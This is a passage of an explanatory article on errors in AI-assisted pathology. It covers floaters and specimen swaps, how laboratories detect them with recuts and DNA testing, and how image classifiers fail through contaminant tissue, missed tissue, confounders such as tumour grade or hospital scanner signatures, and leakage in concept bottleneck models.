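Individual laboratories can have much higher contamination rates than average. *Measurement of stainer bath contamination and evaluation of common mitigation strategies* (2012) tested 72 staining machines with blank slides. On average, 2.3% of the blanks picked up tissue, but on the worst machine 36.4% did. Each bath held fragments of about eight tissue types. In *Tissue Contamination during Transportation of Formalin-Fixed, Paraffin-Embedded Blocks*, Carll, Fuja and colleagues (2022) sent cassettes of crumbly and spongy tissue through a pneumatic tube together and found a contamination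 rate of 14.9%. They designed the conditions to cause contamination, so this is not an estimate for routine work.

Mislabelling is harder to measure. *Evaluation of errors related to surgical pathology specimens of different hospital departments* found that 219 of 5,617 specimens (3.9%) at one Iranian centre did not match their labels. This figure includes only mismatches that somebody noticed, not swaps that left both labels plausible, so it is a poor guide to how many mix-ups reach a signed report.

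Scanning faults seem to be rarer where laboratories have good routines. *An equivalency and efficiency study for one year digital pathology* covers a month in which one institute scanned 20,635 slides. Pathologists reported 29 for rescanning and asked for the original glass slides in 18 cases, three of them because tissue lay outside the scanned area. But a pathologist who sees only the scan may not notice that a small fragment is missing.

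Few of these errors end in court. Irmakci and colleagues cite a review of 276 legal cases over misdiagnosis between 2004 and 2010, only one of which involved a floater. They suggest that harm is rare because pathology residents learn early to recognise tissue that does not belong. Some contaminants may also have caused wrong diagnoses that nobody traced to them.

### How laboratories exclude an error

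The simplest test for a floater is to cut a fresh section from the wax block. A fragment picked up in the water bath or the staining machine is only on the original slide, so it should not appear on the new one. Tissue that entered before the wax hardened is part of the block and may well appear again.

A fresh section can make a real lesion look like contamination, or fail to show contamination that is present. A small genuine lesion may run out after a few sections, and CAP notes that suspicious clusters sometimes appear only in deeper levels (sections from further into the block) and are gone from the slides cut next. CAP also describes a block that had a high contamination score in a genetic tumour test. The first slide cut from it showed no foreign tissue, but the last showed a fragment that DNA testing confirmed came from someone else.

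The routine check against the specimen description can also reveal foreign tissue. A slide with four pieces of tissue is suspect if the description lists three. The clinical history can expose an error too. In the case Burke and colleagues report, the history, the endoscopy and the slide did not agree, and noticing this may have spared the patient major surgery.

Specimen tracking is meant to prevent swaps. Borrecho, Nina and colleagues (2026), in *GrandQC adaptation as an artificial intelligence tool for quantitative artifact detection*, describe a laboratory in Coimbra, Portugal, where staff scan the code on the container or request form to print the matching cassette. But the code only identifies the container, so it cannot show that the right tissue went into it. In the stomach case, someone may have put biopsies from two examinations into a container with the man's details, although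 the report describes an error in the pathology laboratory as more likely.

DNA testing can show whether suspect cells on a slide came from the patient. Laboratories usually compare short tandem repeats (STRs), short DNA sequences that repeat a different number of times in different people. A technician scrapes the suspect cells off the slide and compares their repeat counts with those of a reference sample. At the University of Nebraska laboratory that CAP describes, as few as 100 cells have given usable results, and staining does not interfere. However, the acid used to soften bone usually destroys the DNA.

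Tumours can complicate the comparison because their short tandem repeats (STRs) may mutate. In one Nebraska case, an endoscopy had seemed normal, but the tissue from it contained a tumour. The tumour's main STR peaks matched the patient's, but it also had many extra peaks. Further tests showed that the tumour had lost proteins that repair DNA, which explained the extra peaks. The laboratory concluded that the tumour was the patient's own.

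Di Stefano, Bussani and colleagues (2026), in *STR typing from punched FFPE tissues*, report a similar suspicion about prostate tissue that surgeons had removed from a 70-year-old man for benign enlargement. Two small fragments on the slide were high-grade urothelial carcinoma, a cancer of the lining of the urinary tract, but nothing in his history suggested this. The researchers punched out cores of carcinoma and of benign prostate from the wax block and compared them at 16 STR sites. All 16 matched, a result about 2.5 × 10²¹ times more probable if both came from one person than if they came from two unrelated people.

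The match between the two cores ruled out a stray fragment, which the doctors had feared would undercut the evidence for the diagnosis. It did not rule out every mix-up, because both cores came from the same block and would also have matched if the whole block had belonged to another man. To test for that, the laboratory needs a reference from outside the block, such as a cheek swab or blood sample from the patient, or tissue from an earlier case known to be his.

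Laboratories do not run DNA tests on every slide. The Nebraska laboratory, which takes cases from around the United States, tested nearly 100 in 2024. Pathologists assume a slide is sound until something about it does not fit. This is reasonable only if someone would notice the problem, and most slide classifiers are not trained to recognize foreign tissue.

### Adding foreign tissue to four models

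Irmakci and colleagues, whose study later appeared in the journal *Modern Pathology*, measured what happens when a classifier meets a contaminant. They trained four models on slides from their own hospital, all of them with attention-based averaging of tiles:

- The first detected decidual arteriopathy, an abnormality of the mother's blood vessels that accompanies high blood pressure in pregnancy (2,336 placentas).
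- The second estimated how many weeks a pregnancy had lasted (846 placentas).
- The third sorted placental slides into three kinds of lesion or none (833 placentas).
- The fourth detected prostate cancer in needle biopsies (2,602 blocks from 647 patients).

The contaminants came from nine slides, one each of bladder, blood, colon, fallopian tube, placenta, prostate, skin, small bowel and umbilical cord. The researchers picked tiles at random from one of these slides and added the numbers representing them to the set for the patient's tiles. "10% contaminant" means ten foreign tiles for every 100 of the patient's. The researchers left the patient's own tiles unchanged, so all the original evidence was still there.

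| Model | Measure | No contaminant | With contaminant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decidual arteriopathy | Balanced accuracy (0.5 is chance) | 0.74 | 0.69 with 1% prostate; close to chance with 10% |
| Length of pregnancy | Average error | 1.66 weeks | 2.37 weeks with 5% bladder; 3.36 with 10%; 6.87 with 30% |
| Placental lesions | Slides wrongly classified as a blood clot | 4 | 26.5 with 20% blood; 64.2 with 70% |
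| Prostate cancer | False positives among 314 cases | 20 | 51 with 10% bladder; 197 with 100% |

The paper's abstract disagrees with its detailed results. The abstract gives the error of 2.37 weeks for 10% bladder rather than 5%, and describes the blood errors as missed clots rather than falsely detected ones. The table uses the detailed results.

The direction of the error depended on the contaminating tissue. Small bowel, fallopian tube and bladder led to false positives for decidual arteriopathy, while blood, umbilical cord and prostate led to false negatives. A laboratory therefore could not correct for contamination by raising or lowering the model's threshold.

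Summary statistics understated the damage. With 30% bladder tissue, the estimates of gestational age were off by almost seven weeks on average, but R², a measure of how closely they tracked the true values, fell only from 0.75 to 0.72 because all the estimates had dropped by similar amounts and so kept their order. With 20% blood, the lesion model's balanced accuracy fell only from 0.894 to 0.891, although the model misclassified more than 20 additional slides as clots.

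The most striking result came from adding ten bladder tiles to each prostate case. The tiles covered 0.033 square millimetres, about a thirtieth of the area of an average contaminant, yet the prostate model gave false positives in 306 of 316 cases. This is a worst case, because the researchers chose the tiles that received the most attention from the model. The bladder slide also came from a low-grade tumour, so the model was responding to real tumour cells from the wrong organ. That makes the error easier to understand, but the same error led to the removal of the man's stomach.

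Tiles of contaminating tissue often received more attention than tiles of the patient's own tissue. The pregnancy model gave an average prostate tile twice the weight of an average placenta tile, which left less weight for the placenta. Irmakci and colleagues regard any significant attention to a contaminant as a critical failure, because it shows that the model has not learned which diseases belong to which tissue.

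That conclusion goes further than their results, since the pregnancy model gave high attention weights to umbilical cord without becoming less accurate. The changed diagnoses are much stronger evidence of a problem. High attention on foreign tissue may even help a careful reader. In one prostate case with 10% bladder tissue, three of the four most heavily weighted tiles were bladder, and a pathologist looking at them would have a good chance of recognising that the tissue was foreign.

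It is unclear how well the results apply to current products. Each kind of contaminant came from a single slide, and the tiles were scattered samples, whereas a real floater is one connected fragment. The networks that encoded the tiles were trained on everyday photographs, unlike today's pathology foundation models. Detectors built on foundation models were less affected by the fat that Kaczmarzyk and colleagues added to lymph node slides, but fat is also much less misleading than a bladder tumour. *Artificial Intelligence in Placental Pathology*, a 2025 review, still warns that models may mistake foreign material for disease.

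Accidental contaminants have caused errors too. Irmakci and colleagues cite a study in which one floater among 80 slides made a model report a breast cancer metastasis. In another, a pancreatic cancer model's only false positive in 34 slides came from stomach tissue that the biopsy needle picked up on its way.

### Software that finds damaged tissue

The best-developed software checks look for physical faults. GrandQC, a free tool from Weng, Seper and colleagues (2024), uses one network to separate tissue from background and another to mark artefacts. It detects folds, blur, pen marks, air bubbles, slide edges, dark spots and foreign objects such as threads. It has no category for human tissue from the wrong patient.

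Weng and colleagues measured GrandQC's accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. A score of 1 is a perfect match. GrandQC scored 0.957 for tissue and between 0.919 and 0.938 for artefact-free tissue, depending on the magnification. For the artefact test, a technician deliberately produced faulty slides.

The researchers also tested whether GrandQC prevents wrong diagnoses. Artefacts had caused existing AI models to report tumour in 7 of 33 benign regions of bowel and 18 of 105 benign regions of lung. After GrandQC masked the artefacts, none of these false tumour calls remained.

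Masking cannot recover tissue hidden by an artefact. If a fold covers the only focus of cancer, masking the fold removes the cancer from the analysis. Weng and colleagues suggest asking a pathologist to review slides with large masked areas. The tool can also mask diseased tissue that has no artefact. In some heavily pigmented melanomas of the eye, it misclassified the pigment as air bubbles.

Borrecho and colleagues ran GrandQC on all 544 biopsy slides from one day at the Coimbra laboratory. The tool took a median of 24 seconds per slide and marked a median of 1.46% of the tissue, mostly for dark spots and blur. A small percentage can still matter, and the team cites a 2021 experiment in which blur that a pathologist could tolerate caused a model to classify 4.95% of tumours as benign.

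### Software that misses tissue

Before a model can analyse a slide, software has to find the tissue on it. Any tissue the software misses never reaches the model, so no heatmap can show it. *The impact of tissue detection on diagnostic artificial intelligence algorithms* (Boman, Mulliqi and colleagues, 2026) compared two detection methods on 27,272 slides of prostate biopsies. A traditional method, which separates tissue from background by pixel brightness, found no tissue on 138 slides, while a trained network found none on 24.

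A complete failure to find tissue is fairly safe because the system can report an error. Partial failures are more dangerous because the model still returns a grade. Where both methods found tissue, switching between them changed the predicted cancer grade on 120 of 3,459 malignant slides (3.5%), and neither method was clearly better on those 120. In one example, the traditional method missed a large piece of tissue and the model classified a cancerous slide as benign. Average grading accuracy was about the same with both methods, so the problem could easily go unnoticed in a standard validation study. Boman and colleagues recommend showing pathologists the outline of the tissue the model received.

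In *SCOUT*, Tommasino and Rinaldi (2026) applied a stricter test to slides from several sources. They counted an outline as a failure if it missed more than 2% of the tissue, lost most of a sizeable fragment or included too much background. The five published detectors they tested failed on 29 to 95% of cases, even after tuning. GrandQC failed on a third of cases with the standard stain and on every case with immunohistochemistry, which marks a chosen protein and often leaves the rest of the tissue pale. Its developers had not trained it for such stains.

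Weng and colleagues had reported a very different result for GrandQC, with two reviewers finding no significant missed tissue on 600 routine slides. The reviewers judged standard-stain slides by eye, whereas Tommasino and Rinaldi used fixed limits that nobody has tested against harm to patients. The true rate of clinically important failures is probably between the two studies' results.

In its developers' own tests, SCOUT failed on 18.6% of cases. The system flags doubtful slides for human review. When it flagged 31% of slides, these included 62% of the failed cases, leaving 11 of 113 cases with an error and no warning. A stricter setting reduced this to 3, but 69% of cases needed review.

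### Software that looks for unfamiliar tissue

Irmakci and colleagues doubt that a screening model could catch contaminants by detecting unfamiliar tissue. The model would have to recognise every tissue in every state of disease, and a model that good would make the single-purpose classifier unnecessary.

*Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this objection by describing only the familiar diagnoses. Its method, ZIO, builds a reference for each diagnosis by combining the numbers a foundation model gives to the diagnosis's name with those it gives to one example slide. A new slide's score is its similarity to the closest reference, and a low score means the classifier should not be used on that slide.

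In the main test, the familiar diagnoses were the two most common types of lung cancer. The researchers report that the chance of a familiar slide scoring higher than an unfamiliar one was 0.99 when the unfamiliar slides showed brain tumours, about 0.95 for breast cancer and 0.87 for rare lung cancers. Guessing would give 0.5. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar slides also accepted about 23% of the breast cancer slides in one collection.

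ZIO could therefore catch many swaps between organs, such as a brain slide filed as lung, but it is unlikely to catch a floater. One version describes the whole slide with a single set of numbers, which a fragment of 1 square millimetre may hardly change. The other compares individual tiles but bases the score on the ten that best match each known diagnosis. If a lung cancer slide also contains a fragment of bladder, the lung tiles will normally determine the score and the bladder will have no effect.

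Checking every tile separately would cause many false alarms. On an ordinary slide with 10,000 tiles, a threshold that wrongly rejected 5% of familiar tiles would flag 500. Flagged tissue could also be either a contaminant or a rare disease that the patient has, so the system should send the slide to a pathologist rather than delete the flagged tiles.

Once someone suspects a floater, image search can help find where it came from. Irmakci and colleagues mention that Pantanowitz and colleagues used a version of the search system Yottixel in 2021 to suggest a floater's probable source. A pathologist has to mark the suspicious region first, so the system does not detect contaminants by itself. Two patients' bowel cancers can also look very similar, so a match suggests a source for the laboratory to test but does not prove it.

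### Errors that leave no trace in the image

Suppose two women have breast biopsies and someone swaps the labels on the containers. Both slides are clean, in focus and contain only breast tissue. A perfect classifier would diagnose each slide correctly, but each diagnosis would go to the wrong woman. A program that receives only the images could not detect the swap, because correctly labelled slides could look exactly the same.

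A scan file may include a photograph of the slide's label, which could help detect a sample mix-up. Analysis software often ignores this photograph for privacy reasons. The SCOUT package never opens label images because they may identify the patient, and Borrecho and colleagues anonymised their slides before running GrandQC. These precautions are sensible, but they also prevent the software from checking whose slide it has received.

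An AI system could exclude some mix-ups if the laboratory gave it access to barcodes, specimen descriptions and scanning records. It could then report whether the slide label matched the case and whether the number of tissue pieces matched the description. But if samples were swapped in the clinic, before the laboratory assigned a barcode, all these records could match and still identify the wrong patient. Probably only comparing the tissue's DNA with a sample taken separately from each patient would reveal the swap.

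## Right answers that rest on the wrong evidence

Even when a slide is clean, correctly labelled and free of foreign tissue, a classifier can reach the right diagnosis from evidence unrelated to the disease. For example, most cancer slides in a training collection might come from a specialist hospital whose scanner makes images slightly bluer. A model that responded only to the blue tint would classify most slides correctly, including those of new patients at the same hospitals. It would fail on cancer slides without the tint and on tinted slides without cancer.

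The tint is a confounder, a feature that correlates with the diagnosis in the data and lets a model score well without detecting the disease feature. Learning to depend on a confounder is called shortcut learning. Training rewards only correct labels, so nothing in it favours the disease feature over a confounder that predicts the label equally well. The coloured squares planted in the Hägele and Kaczmarzyk studies were artificial confounders. Natural ones are harder to find, because they can be other features of the tumour or faint traces left by the laboratory.

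### How a model can seem to detect a mutation

Some of the best evidence on shortcuts comes from models that predict biomarkers, here meaning molecular properties of a tumour that help doctors choose a treatment. Laboratories measure biomarkers with genetic tests or special stains. Predicting them from an ordinary slide would be faster and cheaper, but a pathologist usually cannot see a gene mutation on such a slide, so cannot check the prediction by eye.

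Mutations tend to occur alongside features a pathologist can see, such as grade, a rating of how abnormal the tumour looks. In an invented group of 400 patients, 160 of 200 high-grade tumours and 40 of 200 low-grade tumours carry a certain mutation. An imaginary model that responds only to grade flags 90% of high-grade tumours and 10% of low-grade tumours as having the mutation, whether or not they carry it.

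| Invented example | Mutated tumours flagged | Unmutated tumours flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 148 of 200 (74%) | 52 of 200 (26%) |
| High grade only | 144 of 160 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Low grade only | 4 of 40 (10%) | 16 of 160 (10%) |

Across all patients, the model appears to detect the mutation. Splitting the patients by grade, called stratification, shows that it flags mutated and unmutated tumours equally often within either grade, so it adds no information beyond the grade.

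A permutation test estimates how good a result would look if the labels were unrelated to the model's predictions. The simplest version shuffles the mutation labels among all 400 patients, counts how many of the model's 200 flagged tumours are now labelled "mutated", and repeats this thousands of times. The count averages 100, so the real figure of 148 looks like strong evidence that the model detects the mutation. A stratified version shuffles labels only among patients with the same grade, which keeps each grade's share of mutations the same. The count then averages 148, the same as the real figure, so the test gives no evidence that the model detects anything beyond grade.

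Testing on new patients might not reveal the problem. The model would do just as well at a second hospital if mutation and grade were linked in the same way there, but no better than chance if half the tumours of each grade had the mutation.

### Subgroup results in 8,221 patients

In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. They first measured which biomarkers occur together or exclude one another, and found strong dependencies. Then they trained several kinds of model, including CLAM (which uses attention weights), a network that treats the slide as a graph of connected regions, and simpler predictors built on the foundation model TITAN. They scored the models within subgroups defined by grade,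 by the total number of mutations in the tumour, or by another biomarker.

They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen tumour with the mutation than to a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The model in the invented example would have an AUROC of 0.74 over all patients but 0.5 within each grade.

Dawood and colleagues gave the journal's reviewers the following endometrial tumour results for TP53, a gene often mutated in cancer. Both models used TITAN and were trained on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection. The researchers used CPTAC, a separate collection, as an outside test.

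| Model | TCGA, all | TCGA, high grade | CPTAC, all | CPTAC, high grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts TP53 only | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Predicts several biomarkers together | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Grade accounts for only part of the TCGA scores, since 0.77 is well above guessing. The rest could be a real effect of the mutation on the tissue or another confounder. The CPTAC scores favour another confounder, at least for the first model, which was close to guessing on high-grade tumours in CPTAC.

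A different TP53 model's performance fell from 0.70 on high-grade TCGA tumours to 0.36 on high-grade CPTAC tumours, where it tended to give mutated tumours lower scores than unmutated ones. Dawood and colleagues attribute this to a weaker link between grade and mutation in CPTAC. That can't be the whole explanation, because every tumour in the comparison was high-grade and losing the grade signal should leave performance at about 0.5. Another cue may have had the opposite association with mutation in the new patients, or the group may have been small enough for chance to affect the result.

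One reviewer suspected that differences between patient populations had caused the drops. Dawood and colleagues repeated the analysis on 717 white breast cancer patients and found the same pattern. For the oestrogen receptor, which determines whether hormone treatment is likely to work, the AUROC was 0.85 across all these patients and 0.66 in those with grade 1 tumours. When they trained separate breast cancer models for each grade, the TP53 score fell from 0.84 to about 0.73. Some of that fall may be due to smaller training sets.

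The same reviewer suggested building the links between biomarkers into the models. But the models that predicted several biomarkers together could learn those links, and their scores still dropped within subgroups. Dawood and colleagues also do not expect larger collections alone to solve the problem, because a collection would need to include nearly every plausible combination of biomarkers.

University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that AI systems scored just over 80% on certain tasks, while the pathologist's grade alone, with no image analysis, scored about 75%. A developer who reports only the 80% omits that most of this performance could be achieved using the grade already in the pathology report.

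### Cutting out cells with a laser

Stratification works only for confounders that someone has thought of and recorded. In *Deceptive learning in histopathology* (2024), Sahar Shahamatdar and colleagues reported a more direct test. They trained networks on 221 slides of lung adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer, to tell tumours with a KRAS mutation from those with an EGFR mutation. The two mutations call for different drugs. On ordinary slides the networks did better than chance.

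An ordinary slide has one mutation label for the whole tumour, though much of its tissue has nothing to do with the mutation. For the harder test, the researchers used a laser under a microscope to cut out small clusters of cells and measured the mutations in each cluster. Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Explainable AI busts open black boxes* compares these measurements to a cheat sheet, because they gave the right answers for cells that no pathologist could have labelled by eye. The networks failed on these clusters. On whole slides, they had relied on a link between the mutations and the tumour's histological subtype, the pattern in which its cells grow.

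In one case the institute shows, the model correctly classified a slide as KRAS-negative but labelled some of its cells as mutated. A test that checked only the slide's classification would have counted this as a success.

Isolated clusters also look different from the networks' training slides, which may explain some of the failure. But the group found that networks used sound strategies for two other tasks, detecting tumour and identifying the organ where a tumour began. Pathologists do both by eye, so the tissue contains the evidence. Shortcuts are a greater danger when the real sign is faint or absent and a confounder is easy to detect.

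*Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a review of 110 studies, finds that together they support the view that ordinary slides hold molecular information. Mount Sinai reports that a later model, developed by Gabriele Campanella, could reliably detect EGFR mutations in lung adenocarcinoma. Neither finding establishes what the models respond to, because a model can also score reliably by using a confounder that consistently accompanies the molecular change.

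### Traces of the hospital

Hospitals differ in how they fix, cut, stain and scan tissue, and these differences leave a recognisable signature in the image. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that more than 140 institutions contributed tissue to TCGA, and that each tissue source code stands for one institution and one type of cancer. A model that can recognise the source from its signature can therefore identify the cancer type as well.

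Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, show how this produces errors. They trained a network to separate two lung cancers, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, using slides from two TCGA centres, and tested it on slides from a third centre, Asterand. It misclassified 48 of 256 adenocarcinoma images (19%). When they added Asterand's squamous images to the training data, but not its adenocarcinomas, the network misclassified 198 of the 256 adenocarcinoma images (77%), apparently because it had learned to treat Asterand's signature as a sign of squamous cancer. Its errors on Asterand's squamous images fell from 149 of 257 to 2.

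The added images also made squamous cancer the more common label in training, which could have biased some answers toward it even without the signature. Still, errors on the withheld cancer rose by 7 to 57 percentage points in every configuration the researchers tried, with three kinds of network and up to five centres.

Those networks were first trained on everyday photographs. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) trained slide classifiers on six pathology foundation models to see whether these models avoid the problem. They varied the link between hospital and diagnosis from none to complete, kept the number of training slides the same, and always tested on slides without the link. Accuracy generally fell as the link grew stronger. They also tried ComBat, a standard statistical correction that removes each hospital's average shift and spread from the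 data. It lowered the overall score in 34 of 48 set-ups, possibly because it removed useful information along with the hospital signature.

### Measuring the hospital signal

Researchers can check whether tissue type or hospital does more to determine which tiles get similar numbers from a foundation model. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, take each tile and find two sets of neighbours. One set has the five nearest tiles of the same tissue class from other hospitals, at an average distance d₁. The other has the five nearest tiles of a different class from the same hospital, at an average distance d₂. The margin is

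(d₂ − d₁) / (d₂ + d₁)

A positive margin means that tissue class outweighs hospital for that tile. For example, if d₁ is 0.2 and d₂ is 0.3, the margin is 0.2. That was also the highest median margin among 20 pathology models tested on lymph node tiles from the Camelyon collection. The table shows five of the 20, along with DINOv2-B, a general image model included for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy at identifying the hospital | Median margin | Tiles with a margin of zero or below |
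|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.957 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 0.954 | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| UNI | 0.999 | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.999 | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 1.000 | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B (everyday photographs) | 0.912 | 0.05 | 34.5% |

All the models also separated tumour from normal tissue well, so a high score on that task reveals little about the strength of the hospital signal. Several models trained on pathology slides had lower margins than the one trained on everyday photographs. When the researchers introduced an artificial link between hospital and diagnosis, models with higher margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three collections.

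Recent attempts to reduce the hospital signal have had considerable success, and they mostly report the robustness index. To compute it, researchers look at each tile's nearest neighbours and count those from the same tissue but a different hospital, and those from the same hospital but a different tissue. The index is the first count divided by the sum of the two. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 with further training, and accuracy on other tasks mostly improved too.

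In November 2026, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* described SPECTRA, an open method that uses pieces of 46 human tissues prepared with 13 stains and scanned on seven scanners. It trains a model to produce similar numbers for the same spot across stains and scanners, and dissimilar numbers for different spots. This raised the index of all seven models tested to between 0.84 and 0.91.

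At 0.9, one in ten of the counted neighbours still matches by hospital instead of tissue. The SPECTRA team also used the index to choose which version of each model to keep, so it is not a fully independent test of the result. Grisi and colleagues add that on Camelyon the index ignores more than half of the tiles, because those tiles have no neighbours of either kind close enough to count. Neither method was designed to handle a confounder such as grade, which is a real property of the tumour and looks the same on every scanner.

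### Age, sex and race

In 2021 Frederick Howard and colleagues showed that a model could also infer patients' ethnicity from the hospital signatures in TCGA slides, because the contributing hospitals served different populations. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) cites evidence that such signatures inflate accuracy when the same hospitals supply both training and test slides.

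In December 2025 a team led by Kun-Hsing Yu at Harvard Medical School reported that pathology models could infer patients' demographics from their slides, which pathologists do not expect to be able to do. The models' accuracy differed between groups defined by race, sex or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks tested. If one kind of lung cancer is rarer in a certain group, a model that infers a patient belongs to that group may be less likely to diagnose that cancer, even when the tissue clearly shows it. Unequal numbers of training slides from different groups could also cause such gaps, so a gap in accuracy alone does not prove that a model used demographics as a shortcut.

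### Why a heatmap on the tumour cannot expose the fault

A heatmap shows which tissue influenced a model's prediction, but not which property of that tissue mattered. High-grade cells and mutated cells are often the same cells. If a model meant to detect a mutation responds only to grade, a faithful heatmap will still highlight the tumour, and deleting the tumour from the image will still change the prediction. A pathologist would expect both results from a model that detected the mutation itself.

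Hospital signatures are even less visible, because stain and scanner affect every tile. A model can use the colour of the tumour tiles to identify the hospital, and its heatmap will then mark the tumour for a reason unrelated to disease. Removing a tile removes both its colour and its cells, so it cannot separate the two. An experimenter would have to change one and keep the other, for instance with a counterfactual image, which is altered to change the model's output.

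Studying a single slide, however carefully, would not have revealed the fault in the invented example either. Finding it required comparing mutated and unmutated tumours of the same grade across many patients. A pathologist checking one case has no access to this evidence unless the developer has published it.

### When a correlated sign is good evidence

A defender of these models can reply that doctors routinely use correlated signs. A cough makes pneumonia more likely, and a high tumor grade makes a TP53 mutation more likely. On this view, a model that predicts well does not need to detect the mutation itself.

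The reply is right in principle, but the invented example shows its limits. Half of the 400 tumours are mutated, so the odds of a mutation are 1 to 1. Among flagged tumours they are 148 to 52, or nearly 3 to 1, so the flag is useful evidence for a doctor who does not know the grade. A doctor who knows that the tumour is high-grade already has odds of 160 to 40, or 4 to 1. Among flagged high-grade tumours the odds are 144 to 36, which is still 4 to 1, so the flag adds no information. A doctor who treats it as a second, independent sign counts the same evidence twice.

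The link must also hold for the patient in question. Biology supports the link between grade and TP53, although the link is stronger in some groups of patients than in others. The link between scanner and cancer type in TCGA comes from how people assembled the collection, so there is no reason to expect it at another hospital. Even a sound link can fail for an unusual tumour. Mucinous breast cancers, which produce a lot of mucus, mostly have oestrogen and progesterone receptors, but the model in *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* classified most tiles from these tumours as lacking them. The researchers thought that too few training examples might be part of the cause.

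The harm an error does depends on the decision it affects. In bowel cancer, BRAF mutations often accompany microsatellite instability, in which the tumour has lost part of its ability to repair DNA. A model that confuses the two may still have a high overall score, but it could lead to the wrong treatment. Patients with microsatellite instability often respond to immunotherapy, while doctors treat the common BRAF mutation with drugs that block BRAF and related signals. Dawood and colleagues accept such predictions for deciding which patients to test first, as long as a molecular test confirms the result. A correlated sign is good enough for that purpose if the model rarely misses a mutation in any subgroup, including the low-grade tumours, where the invented model missed 36 of 40.

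## Explanations in terms of tissue features

A heatmap shows only where on the slide a model's evidence is, so other methods try to identify the tissue property the model used, in words or pictures. Some build named tissue properties into the model, and others look for them in an existing model.

### Diagnosing from named features

A concept bottleneck model works in two steps. One network scores the image on a fixed list of human-named features, called concepts. A second, usually simpler network receives only those scores and produces the diagnosis. Readers can therefore see everything the second step used. They can also correct a score, for example by raising "necrosis" (dead tissue) from 0.2 to 1, and see how the diagnosis changes.

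Prostate cancer suits this design because pathologists already grade it from a list of features. They assign each tumour region a Gleason pattern from 3 to 5, based on how far its glands have lost their normal form. Pattern 3 consists of separate, well-formed glands. Pattern 4 includes poorly formed glands and cribriform glands, which are sheets of cells with several holes. Pattern 5 includes cords of cells, solid groups and comedonecrosis, in which the centre of a tumour nest has died.

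*Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2025) presents GleasonXAI, a network that identifies named tissue features and derives Gleason patterns from them. It was developed with the help of 54 pathologists. Three pathologists outlined and named the features on each of 1,015 small tissue samples. The network gives every pixel a probability for each feature, and a fixed table converts features into Gleason patterns. It reached a Dice score of 0.713 for the patterns, compared with 0.691 for networks trained on the patterns directly, so naming the features did not reduce accuracy.

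The pathologists agreed less about the features than about the patterns. A clear majority chose the same pattern for 97.5% of tissue pixels, but the same feature for only 86.4%. For comedonecrosis and three other rare features, 88 to 95% of the marked pixels were marked by only one pathologist. GleasonXAI never ranked comedonecrosis as the most likely feature, although pathologists need to look for it when assessing a patient's risk.

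The fixed table makes GleasonXAI's last step fully transparent, but an ordinary neural network still classifies glands as cribriform and could rely on a confounder to do so. This is less troubling than an unexplained grade, because a pathologist can check the gland for holes. The design is less suited to predicting gene mutations, because nobody has a complete list of the visible features that a mutation produces.

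### Information that leaks through the scores

A bottleneck fully explains the diagnosis only if each score contains no information beyond the feature it is named after. Suppose a model gives necrotic tumours a necrosis score of 0.90 if they come from one hospital and 0.99 if they come from another. Both scores correctly indicate necrosis. But if the second hospital treats more advanced cancers, the last step can learn that scores above 0.95 indicate a high grade. The reader then sees a diagnosis based on necrosis, although it also depends on which hospital the slide came from.

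Researchers call this leakage. It can arise when both steps are trained together, because extra information in the scores improves the diagnosis without making the scores less accurate as measures of the feature. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model in which the concept "young" encodes the name of a basketball team. Leakage does not show up in ordinary accuracy figures, so the paper tests for it using the concepts least related to the label. It trains one simple classifier on the true values of these concepts and another on the model's scores for them. If the scores predict the label much better than the true values do, the scores must contain extra information.

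*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines two more general measures. Concept-task leakage is the information a score gives about the label beyond what the concept's true value gives. Interconcept leakage is the extra information that scores give about one another. Both are zero if the scores contain no information beyond the true values.

A low leakage value can still mislead. When *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, a standard bottleneck had a concept-task leakage of 0.052 and ProbCBM had 0.108. A third design, ECBM, scored 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

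*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that the field should tolerate leakage, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a strict bottleneck must therefore throw away useful evidence. In a test on bird photographs with only 22 named features, a strict model identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 additional unnamed numbers reached 73.3% and scored the named features about as accurately as the strict model did.

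The leaky model also used the named features in much the same way as the strict model. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species matched the strict model's, compared with 4.5 between two strict models trained from different starting points. This similarity depended on changing the training to reward the model for correct answers when it was given the true value of every concept. Without that change, only 2.0 of the five matched. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than an equally partial one from an inaccurate model.

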